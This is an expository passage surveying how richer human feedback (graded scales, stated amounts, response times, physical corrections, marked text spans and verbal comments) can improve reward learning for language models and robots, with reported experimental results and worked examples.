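More levels let raters express finer differences, but raters also have to use those levels consistently. One member of White's team rated HalfCheetah clips on scales with two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels led to better robots than those with two or eight, though the test involved only one expert and three runs per scale. When a program gave the ratings, more levels helped a two-legged walker but hurt a four-legged robot, perhaps because of where the experimenters set the boundaries between levels.

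*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tests how the number of levels on a rating scale affects AI judges' scores. The three models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, return a score or a choice without writing an explanation. Each model scored 1,500 headlines for humour, 1,500 replies for helpfulness and 1,500 summaries for relevance. The original scales had four levels for humour and five for helpfulness and relevance. Agrawal and Mamidi replaced them with scales of three or seven levels and left the texts unchanged. The table shows how far the average score moved, as a percentage of the full scale.

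| Quality and new scale | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, three levels | −2.8 | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| Humour, seven levels | −7.6 | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| Helpfulness, three levels | +2.2 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, seven levels | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Relevance, three levels | +5.9 | +7.9 | +1.1 |
| Relevance, seven levels | +2.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

Repeating a question unchanged moved individual scores by less than 1.5 points on average, so many of these shifts are much larger than ordinary variation. The number of levels and their descriptions changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

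The order of the texts changed much less. Jev's scores on the new scales had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with its original scores, where 1 means an identical order. Clef Flash was less stable on relevance, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The new scale might barely affect a system that only picks the highest-scoring reply, but a rule that blocks every reply below a fixed score could start blocking different ones. The shifts therefore affect the absolute judgement that makes scores attractive for safety.

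People may react to a new scale differently from these models. Human scores can also depend heavily on who gives them. The summaries came with relevance ratings from experts and from crowd workers, and Jev's scores correlated at 0.60 with the experts' ratings but only 0.06 with the crowd's. The two groups may have valued different things, or the crowd's ratings may have been very noisy.

Presentation also affects comparisons by AI judges. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked Clef Flash which of two replies was less helpful, in 68 per cent of pairs it picked the one it had already called more helpful.

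## Stating how much better: willingness to pay for a better answer

In the cup example, a ranking was not enough to decide whether the robot should cross the laptop when that was the only route and one trip in ten ended in a spill. The attempt is worth −4.6 if a spill counts −100, but 4.4 if a spill counts only −10. The decision depends on the ratio of the loss from a spill to the gain from a delivery, and crossing is a mistake if that ratio is more than nine.

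People can state how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) asked paid labellers how much money they would give up to get the better of two language model replies. It also proved that knowing only which reply people prefer is not always enough to find the best model.

### Why the order within each prompt is not enough

The same problem arises with language models even when chance plays no part. Training changes the replies to many prompts at once, and a change that improves one reply can make another worse. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical reply, while model B makes small improvements to the spelling and style of two other replies. Comparisons give B two wins and A one, but the medical correction is worth 100 and the other two improvements are worth 0.2 each, so A is better by 100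 to 0.4.

Their theorem concerns training methods that use only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. No such method can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models the developer could train. The proof constructs a case in which any method must fail:

1. Two models differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better reply to prompt 1, and model B gives the better reply to prompt 2.
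2. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and prefers model A, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model B.
3. Both developers answer every comparison in the same way, so the training method receives the same data from each and returns the same model.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of the developers.

More comparisons would not help, because the two developers would never give different answers.

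The theorem matters only if the developer has to make trade-offs. If one model could give the best reply to every prompt, knowing how people rank the replies to each prompt would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation comparisons. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons had a higher loss at the end than at the start. Some of these may have been hard to predict, so the figure doesn't prove that improving one reply required making another worse.

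The theorem also depends on which questions the developer asks. In the example, a one-bit choice between the two whole models would be enough to show which is better. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

### When inconsistent choices reveal strength

A defender of comparisons could reply that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward can be inferred from how often people choose each option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) agree in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this would work if one person compared every pair many times.

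The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of noise on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of replies. In the first, the replies differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one reply gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better reply nearly every time in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, express this problem mathematically by giving each prompt its own noise level q:

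P(reply 1 ≻ reply 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/q)]

The choices reveal only the ratio (r₁ − r₂)/q. Suppose the spelling error lowers r by 0.2 on a prompt where the noise q is 0.04, and the medical error lowers r by 100 on a prompt where q is 20. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so people pick the better reply 99.3 per cent of the time in both. Repeating the questions would only make the estimate of that percentage more precise.

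Real datasets make the problem worse. Whitfill and Slocum note that they usually compare any two replies only once, which isn't enough to show how often people would choose each. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar prompts, but it can't distinguish a large difference from a low level of noise. Developers can't easily estimate the noise for each prompt either. In the HelpSteer3 data that Khorasani and colleagues used for training, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts had only one pair of replies.

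### Asking for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers chose the better of two replies and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In another version, labellers stated the value of each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The final dataset contains both kinds of answer.

Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled more than 25,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. Only one person labelled each pair in the training data, and agreement on a small separate set was about 67 per cent.

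The labellers informally estimated that stating an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing a reply. A small increase is plausible because they had already read both replies. The stated amounts also seem sensible at the extremes. In an example with a high value of 6.34, the worse reply to a question about data structures was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value of 0.13, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

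To learn from the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum fit the difference in reward directly, by minimising

Σ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]²

where x is the prompt and w is the stated value of replacing reply y with reply y′. Suppose the amounts are accurate and cover every pair. The fitted rewards then show which prompts matter more, and maximising them gives the best available model. For their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum built this loss into DPO and called the result cardinal DPO.

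On new pairs, cardinal DPO predicted the stated amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain information beyond the order. But only cardinal DPO was trained on such amounts, so part of its advantage could come from learning how large a typical amount is. Training cardinal DPO on the same amounts after shuffling them between pairs would help separate the two explanations.

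They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution, and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is weak because the model makes an assumption about the noise in people's judgements of a given pair, but not about how reward differences vary between pairs.

### Did the amounts improve training?

Whitfill and Slocum first tested two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. Labellers compared the replies, stated how much they would pay for the better one, and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. In those, cardinal DPO selected an acceptable model 92 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 33 per cent.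 A model counted as acceptable if the labeller preferred it or liked both equally.

This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the test and expanded this one because its results looked promising, so the real advantage may be smaller.

In the next experiment, a reward model supplied the labels. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference in reward for each pair, and ordinary DPO received only the order. Cardinal DPO ended with a 50 per cent higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them as ordinary comparisons. The step counts they report support a ratio of about a seventh, and only for labels without noise.

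The last experiment used the human labels to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Most rows in the table show how often the trained model favoured the reply that people preferred, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
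| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did not get more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. However, both methods' accuracy was close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The Arena-Hard result is an improvement of about 55 per cent, but the model still lost most of the time. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

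The results also depended on how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, cardinal DPO got 65 per cent of all pairs right and ordinary DPO got 50 per cent, but with a stronger one both got 34 per cent. When pairs were weighted by amount, cardinal DPO led at all three settings, by between 4 and 28 percentage points.

### What a stated amount measures

The labellers' answers were hypothetical, since none of them paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found hypothetical answers broadly similar to those given when real money was at stake. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would leave the ratios correct, but exaggerating more for some kinds of improvement than for others would distort the trade-offs.

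The method also assumes that each additional dollar is worth the same to the labeller. This is reasonable for a few dollars, but a labeller who earns $15 an hour can't offer an unlimited sum to prevent a catastrophe. Honest answers would therefore understate how bad the worst outcomes are, and those outcomes matter most for safety. The labeller also may not be the person at risk. When asked what they would spend to get a correct medical reply, a labeller may answer based on their own curiosity, while a patient who relies on that reply could lose much more from a wrong one.

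Labellers may also use money differently. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation (a measure of spread), and justified this by proving that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. That holds for one person's rewards, but different labellers judged different prompts, so rescaling one person's amounts changes how much their prompts count relative to everybody else's. If one labeller saw most of the dangerous replies, the adjustment would shrink real differences. Scores have a similar calibration problem, although here each labeller at least sees both replies together.

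Some labellers may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer when asked, especially about values. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Those raters were judging harm rather than money, but people asked for an exact amount could make up answers in the same way.

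### Strength without money

Many datasets record strength in words, such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that these graded answers have a statistical advantage over a plain choice. The words also give some indication of how reliable a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases they had first called "much better", and in 17 of the 29 they had first called "slightly better".

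Khorasani and colleagues found a similar pattern between raters in HelpSteer3. They checked how often a rater agreed with the other raters of a pair when those others all preferred the same reply. The rater agreed 96 per cent of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and every time when they were moderate or strong. Khorasani and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the steps between the labels are equal.

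A developer who trains on these labels therefore has to assign each one a number. Khorasani and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3 by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier system that counted "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 3 and "much better" as 10. The developer chooses these numbers, so they can't recover a trade-off that the labeller never stated. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) estimates the values from the data instead. But "much better" is still the top of the scale, so a labeller may choose it whether the worse reply is a broken answer about data structures or recommends a dangerous dose.

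People can also compare two preferences directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, even if they concern different prompts. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

The answer is still one bit, and the person gives no numbers, but they can now say that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling. The theorem doesn't apply because the question compares improvements across prompts. A single answer still shows only which improvement is larger. In the cup example, the owner could say that the spill matters more than the delivery, but the robot's decision depends on whether it matters nine times as much. To learn this, a designer would have to ask about intermediate outcomes, or about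 several improvements together.

When Chittepu and colleagues derived these answers from existing AI scores, one version of their method predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative they tested. With answers from an AI judge, the method improved the text the model wrote but did not predict preferences more accurately. They did not test how quickly or reliably people can answer such questions.

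### Response times and agreement as signs of strength

Software can record how long a person takes to choose without asking for anything extra. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. If Δ is the difference in reward, then

Probability of choosing the better option = 1 / [1 + exp(−2aΔ)]

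Average decision time = (a/Δ) · tanh(aΔ)

The choice formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. With a = 1, a person facing a difference of 3 makes a mistake about once in 400 choices, and a person facing a difference of 6 about once in 163,000. A learner with a few dozen choices couldn't tell the two differences apart. But the average decision time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17 units, which is much easier to detect.

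This model predicts large savings for strong preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows far more slowly when response times are added. Its experiments used partly or wholly synthetic data. The 2024 paper's gains also came from simulations, although these drew on three real datasets.

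Results on real judgements of text are less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared language model replies, with four judgements for each pair. They assumed only that a person's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. Response time was still not a useful signal, perhaps because it included the time workers spent on other ratings and explanations.

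Labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between the four raters raised it by 3 points. With agreement, the reward model needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match the standard method, but several people had to judge each pair to measure agreement, so human time did not fall by 30 per cent.

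Both signals have the same weakness as choice frequencies. People quickly agree on an obvious spelling error but may take a long time to spot a dangerous mistake in a medical reply. A system that treats speed or agreement as importance could give the spelling error more weight. A stated amount avoids this confusion, provided the labeller understands the danger.

### When many people disagree

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one set of preferences, which they take to be the developer's. A developer who wants to serve many users also has the problem that comparisons give little extra weight to people who care more.

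Suppose one person gains 1 from reply X, and three others each gain 0.2 from reply Y. X has the larger total benefit, 1 compared with 0.6. If all four choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, the first person picks X 99 per cent of the time and each of the others picks Y 73 per cent of the time, so Y gets 55 per cent of the choices. The first person gains five times as much as each of the others, but the first person's choices are only about twice as far from an even split.

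Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion. This is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. If each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers only one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average. Nash learning, in which two models compete, reaches this limit. The worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and it can be far worse when training must also keep the model close to its starting point.

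These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that distortion depends on how answers are combined and which policies are available, as well as on the feedback. Results can also be good on average but poor for some people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to particular groups of users.

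Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. In their model, everyone judges replies by the same known features but weights them differently. If the designer can ask about any combination of features, one comparison per person is enough to find the reply with the highest average benefit. To find out how unequally people benefit, the designer needs either two comparisons per person or one comparison in which the person also says whether their preference is strong. Either option reveals the full range of preferences in the population.

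Assuming shared features lets an answer about one prompt count as evidence about another, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't allow. Ge and colleagues also give every person's set of weights the same overall size, which rules out the possibility that one person cares more about everything than another.

A developer who collected stated amounts would still need such an assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up people's benefits with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but the developer still has to put those benefits on a common scale. Raw amounts of money give more weight to people who can afford to pay more. If the owner of the laptop would pay $20 to prevent a spill and a wealthier colleague would pay $50, the amounts alone don't show which of them would be worse off after a spill. Dividing each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts gives everyone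 similar weight, including people with little at stake.

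## Correcting a robot's motion and marking passages in a text

A score or a comparison applies to a whole attempt, so the learner has to work out which part of it the person liked or disliked. A person who pushes a robot's arm shows when the robot went wrong and what it should have done instead. Similarly, a reader can mark the passages in a text that need changing. These formats allow far more answers than a choice between two options, and several experiments suggest that they take little extra time.

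### Learning from a push

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when somebody pushes it and returns to the path when they let go, so a person who wants a cup carried lower has to keep pushing until the cup arrives. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

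Their reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the cup or the time it spends above a laptop. A designer supplies the features, and the robot learns the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the robot takes four steps:

1. It bends its planned path to fit the push. The start and end stay in place, and the points near the push move with it, which keeps the path smooth.
2. It adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(planned) and Φ(bent).
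3. It updates the weights θ (theta) according to the rule below.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

θ_new = θ_old + α · [Φ(bent) − Φ(planned)]

The number α sets how much the robot learns from each push. If the bent path has more of some feature than the planned one, the robot raises that feature's weight. The rule comes from a version of the general choice formula in which people want a better path but also want to avoid effort. The robot therefore treats the bent path as better than the planned one, without assuming it is the best possible.

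Changing the weights has a wider effect than changing the path, because after a push away from one obstacle, the robot also keeps further away from the next. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot that carried coffee over a laptop. It learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only adopted each bent path needed more.

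Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds. In three tasks, a robot arm had to keep a cup upright, carry it close to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Because the researchers could not observe what each person privately wanted, they chose the desired path themselves and showed it to the participants first. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used and the time they spent pushing, and brought the robot closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable.

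The robot in the control condition didn't learn, so the study doesn't show whether pushing an arm is better than comparing clips. The learning robot also had an easy problem, because each task had only one unknown weight and the feature it belonged to was known in advance.

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues note that preferences about a movement's timing would need a different way of interpreting the push. The learned weight is also a poor measure of how bad an outcome is. People stop pushing once the robot takes the right path, so the weight grows only until the robot goes round the laptop. If a chair then blocks that path, the robot needs to distinguish a spill penalty of 100 from a penalty of 1, and the pushes don't provide that information. Corrections do have an advantage over comparisons here, because a person can step in before the spill and nobody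 has to produce a clip of one.

### One feature at a time

A robot arm with seven joints is awkward to steer by hand, so someone who pushes it away from the laptop may also tip the cup a little. The update rule treats both changes as intended. In the hypothetical case below, α is 0.5.

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Change in weight if the robot updates every feature | Change in weight if it updates only one |
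|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time above the laptop | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 | 0 |

With the original rule, the robot learns to avoid the laptop but also to prefer a tilted cup, so the person has to push again to make it unlearn that preference. In 2018, the same researchers published a version that updates only the feature that changed most. The person can still correct several features during a task, but only one at a time.

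In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, the two versions did equally well when the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. When the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards the person, the original version needed corrections at 5.24 time steps on average and the new one at 3.56.

They also tested both versions with 12 people, who knew which version they were using. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one at a time led to a significantly better final reward function. When only the height was wrong, the robot kept the cup at a better angle with the new version but learned the right height less accurately than with the original. In both tasks, the new version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. The time and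 force they used to make corrections did not differ significantly between the versions.

Neither version helps if the person's reason for pushing isn't on the list of features. If the robot knows only about the laptop and the angle of the cup, and somebody pushes the arm away from a child, the robot will still change one of its two weights. A more cautious robot could first check whether any feature it knows explains the push, and learn less if none does.

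### Corrections that all end at the goal

The robot keeps the end of its path fixed when it bends the rest, so a correction can give a lot of information about the route but none about the destination. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. The robot is uncertain whether the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean, or reaching a particular square.

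| Feedback | Options open to the person | What the learner can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two paths, both ending at the goal | That the person likes the robot to cross the rug |
| Demonstration | Any path, including ones that end elsewhere | That the person likes the robot to cross the rug, likes a dirty rug or dislikes the goal |
| Correction | Any bend in the planned path, always ending at the goal | That the person likes the robot to cross the rug or likes a dirty rug |

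The reason lies in the choice formula. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth g and that every option c reaches it. The probability of choosing c is then

exp(β · [r(c) + g]) / Σ exp(β · [r(c′) + g]) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward for the route alone. The factor exp(β · g) appears above and below the line and cancels, so people would make the same corrections whether they valued the goal at 10 or at −10. No number of corrections could tell these two rewards apart.

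Picking a goal state has the opposite weakness, since it reveals the destination but not the route. A designer could combine the two formats, or let people move the end of the path as well. The comparison in the rug example also gives the learner no information about the goal, but only because both paths end in the same place. Comparing paths with different endpoints would provide that information.

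### When nobody intervenes

A person supervising a robot spends most of the time doing nothing. Every moment without a push can count as approval, just as leaving an off switch alone can count as a choice. This would give the robot a lot of feedback without extra effort from the person, if people correct mistakes and leave everything else alone.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. The robot's plan was right in 75 per cent of the attempts for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed plans the researchers had prepared,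 and everyone received the full amount.

People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and would correct the incompetent one when it didn't need correcting. People may have grown tired of correcting a robot that kept failing, or given up on it.

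The more mistakes a robot makes, the less reliable silence is as a sign that an attempt was good. Suppose people ignore a third of a robot's mistakes and never correct a good attempt. If the robot gets 25 of 100 attempts wrong, people leave about 8 bad attempts and 75 good ones uncorrected, so 10 per cent of the uncorrected attempts are bad. If it gets 75 wrong, they leave 25 bad attempts and 25 good ones uncorrected, so half are bad. A supervisor who has looked away or left the room is also silent, and a robot that takes this for approval could learn that a dangerous route is fine.

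### Many preferences from one correction

The timing of a correction also carries information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) describes a method that assumes people intervene because things have been getting worse. The method therefore treats the moments before a push as a decline, even though the person had not yet objected.

The method turns each correction into pairs of states and trains a neural network to give the better state in each pair a higher value. After the push, the program divides the corrected path and the rest of the planned path into 30 points each, and treats each corrected point as better than the planned point at the same stage. Before the push, it treats each recorded state as better than the next. With ten recorded states per second, a push after five seconds yields 49 pairs from before it and 30 from after it.

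Wang tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people had given to a robot arm during similar work. The two tests were to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon the person would intervene. Wang also tried one variation that compared the whole of each path after the push, and another that assumed the robot's behaviour first improved and then got worse. The table gives results from when Wang was choosing the settings, and lower numbers are better.

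| Source of the pairs | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence, 0 = perfect) | Error in predicting the intervention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After the push, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After the push, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before the push, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before the push, improvement and then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The points after the push were best for inferring the goal, and the steady decline before it was best for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two did well on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single source on either. The combination worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Unlike the corrections in the rug example, these could reveal the goal because people could guide the arm to a different hole.

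Wang has so far used the learned values only for the two tests, not to teach a robot. The network learned from examples in which the correct goal was already known. The data contained only attempts that somebody had corrected, so the results don't show how to interpret an uncorrected attempt.

### Marking what is wrong with a text

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people mark passages in a text and a language model makes the changes. The results suggest that feedback can be both easy to give and expressive.

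Four raters read pairs of long replies to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a set of restaurant reviews. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better reply. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones in each reply, with nearly four reasons per passage. The language model that had written the reply then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. Each revision became the preferred reply in a training pair with the version before it.

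Marking and comparing a pair of replies took 455 seconds, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for comparing alone. With marking, the developer gets an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, made up of the original comparison and 9.4 pairs of versions. Each training pair therefore takes 44 seconds.

The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little time for about ten marks, each with several reasons. It works out to under four seconds per mark. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain comparison was already slow because raters had to read two long replies and form an opinion of them. If so, marking may have replaced some of the thinking that a comparison requires. The saving would probably be smaller for short replies, which take little time to read.

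Marks also let a rater show that both replies are bad, where they are bad, and why, which a comparison can't do. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, whereas ticking four of the 19 reasons for disliking a passage can carry up to 12 bits. But marking works best for faults in a particular place, because a rater can't highlight something missing, such as a warning left out of a medical reply.

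The raters agreed moderately well about which reply was better, but hardly at all about the exact passages to mark and the reasons for marking them. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and a rater might well accept another's marks. But an unmarked passage is then as ambiguous as a moment when nobody pushes the robot, because the rater may have liked the passage or may have tired of marking.

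### What the extra pairs are worth

CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. The language model wrote both versions in every new pair, and no rater confirmed that the new version was better. The versions of a reply also share most of their text, so the pairs are far from independent. An intermediate version may be worse than the original if half of it follows the old plan and half follows the new one.

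To test how much the number of pairs mattered, the researchers trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on different sets. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Rating from people | Rating from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Better original reply over the other one | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
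| First rewritten passage over the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Complete rewrite over the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version over the one before, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version over the one before, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

With the same number of pairs, switching from plain comparisons to successive versions raised the rating from people by 155 points, equivalent to winning about 71 per cent of the time. Using nearly five times as many pairs added only 14 points, a statistically insignificant gain that brought the win rate to 73 per cent. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better pairs. A developer who expected the format to provide the value of ten comparisons for the effort of one would greatly overestimate it, but it still seems worth the raters' 36 seconds.

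It is less certain how much the effort helped. People judged only 263 pairs of replies, and the model trained on plain comparisons could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points behind the best one. The gap was clearer when an AI judged the replies. The training procedures also differed. The models trained on rewrites first learned to imitate the finished rewrites, although this step alone brought no improvement. They also used a different training objective, because direct preference optimisation could fail completely on pairs of nearly identical replies.

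The experiment also lacks a test in which the model revises its replies without any marks from people, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects what the raters wanted. Some of the gain may come from the model's own ability to improve a draft when asked. CH-Wang and colleagues say that a language model could also provide the marks, but they have not tried it.

### Telling a robot what to change

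People can also correct a robot in words. In the method from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches one attempt and types a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

The system represents both attempts and comments as lists of numbers, or vectors. It first trains on pairs of attempts, each with a sentence describing how the two differ, until the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the difference between the attempts' vectors. Adding a new comment's vector to an attempt's vector then gives an imaginary, improved attempt. The reward model learns to prefer this to the real one, using the Bradley-Terry model. It also learns that the requested change would help more than other changes the person could have asked for. A single comment thus yields several preferences, some of them inferred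 from what the person did not mention.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove, answering 20 queries with this method and 20 with ordinary comparisons. Comments took 11.3 per cent less time per query, including typing, probably because people watched only one attempt instead of two. Participants scored the method 23.9 per cent higher on average across the survey questions, and rated the behaviour it learned significantly higher over the course of the session.

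| Participants satisfied with the method's | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The saving excludes the work done before the first query, when Yang and colleagues collected 321 attempts by the robot and 496 sentences, many of them written by a language model. A developer can reuse this material for every later user, so the preparation per user shrinks as the number of users grows. But the system can interpret comments only about objects that appeared in that material.

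A comment gives a direction but not an amount. "Farther from the stove" doesn't specify how far, or how much extra time the detour is worth, so the person may have to repeat it until the distance is right. Choosing which attempt to show can reduce the repetition. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a step that picks the attempt on which a comment should be most informative. Participants' scores were 8.31 per cent higher with this step than with attempts chosen at random.

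### Saying which features matter

A person who compares two options can also explain the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, including colour, shape and smell. Thirty-six people learned a rule for how tasty each mushroom was and then answered 30 queries. One group of 12 only chose the better mushroom. A second group also chose the better colour, shape and so on. The third group did all of this and also described in words which features had mattered.

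The method treats any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap that feature's values between the two mushrooms and keep the person's answer. If somebody prefers a light, green mushroom to a heavy, red one because of its colour, they should also prefer a heavy, green one to a light, red one. If only one of six features is relevant and the two mushrooms differ in all six, a single answer yields 31 additional pairs.

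The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models for a given number of queries, especially when only a few features mattered. The second group took significantly longer than the first and found it harder to describe their preferences, while the third group did not differ significantly from the first on either measure. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than judging every feature.

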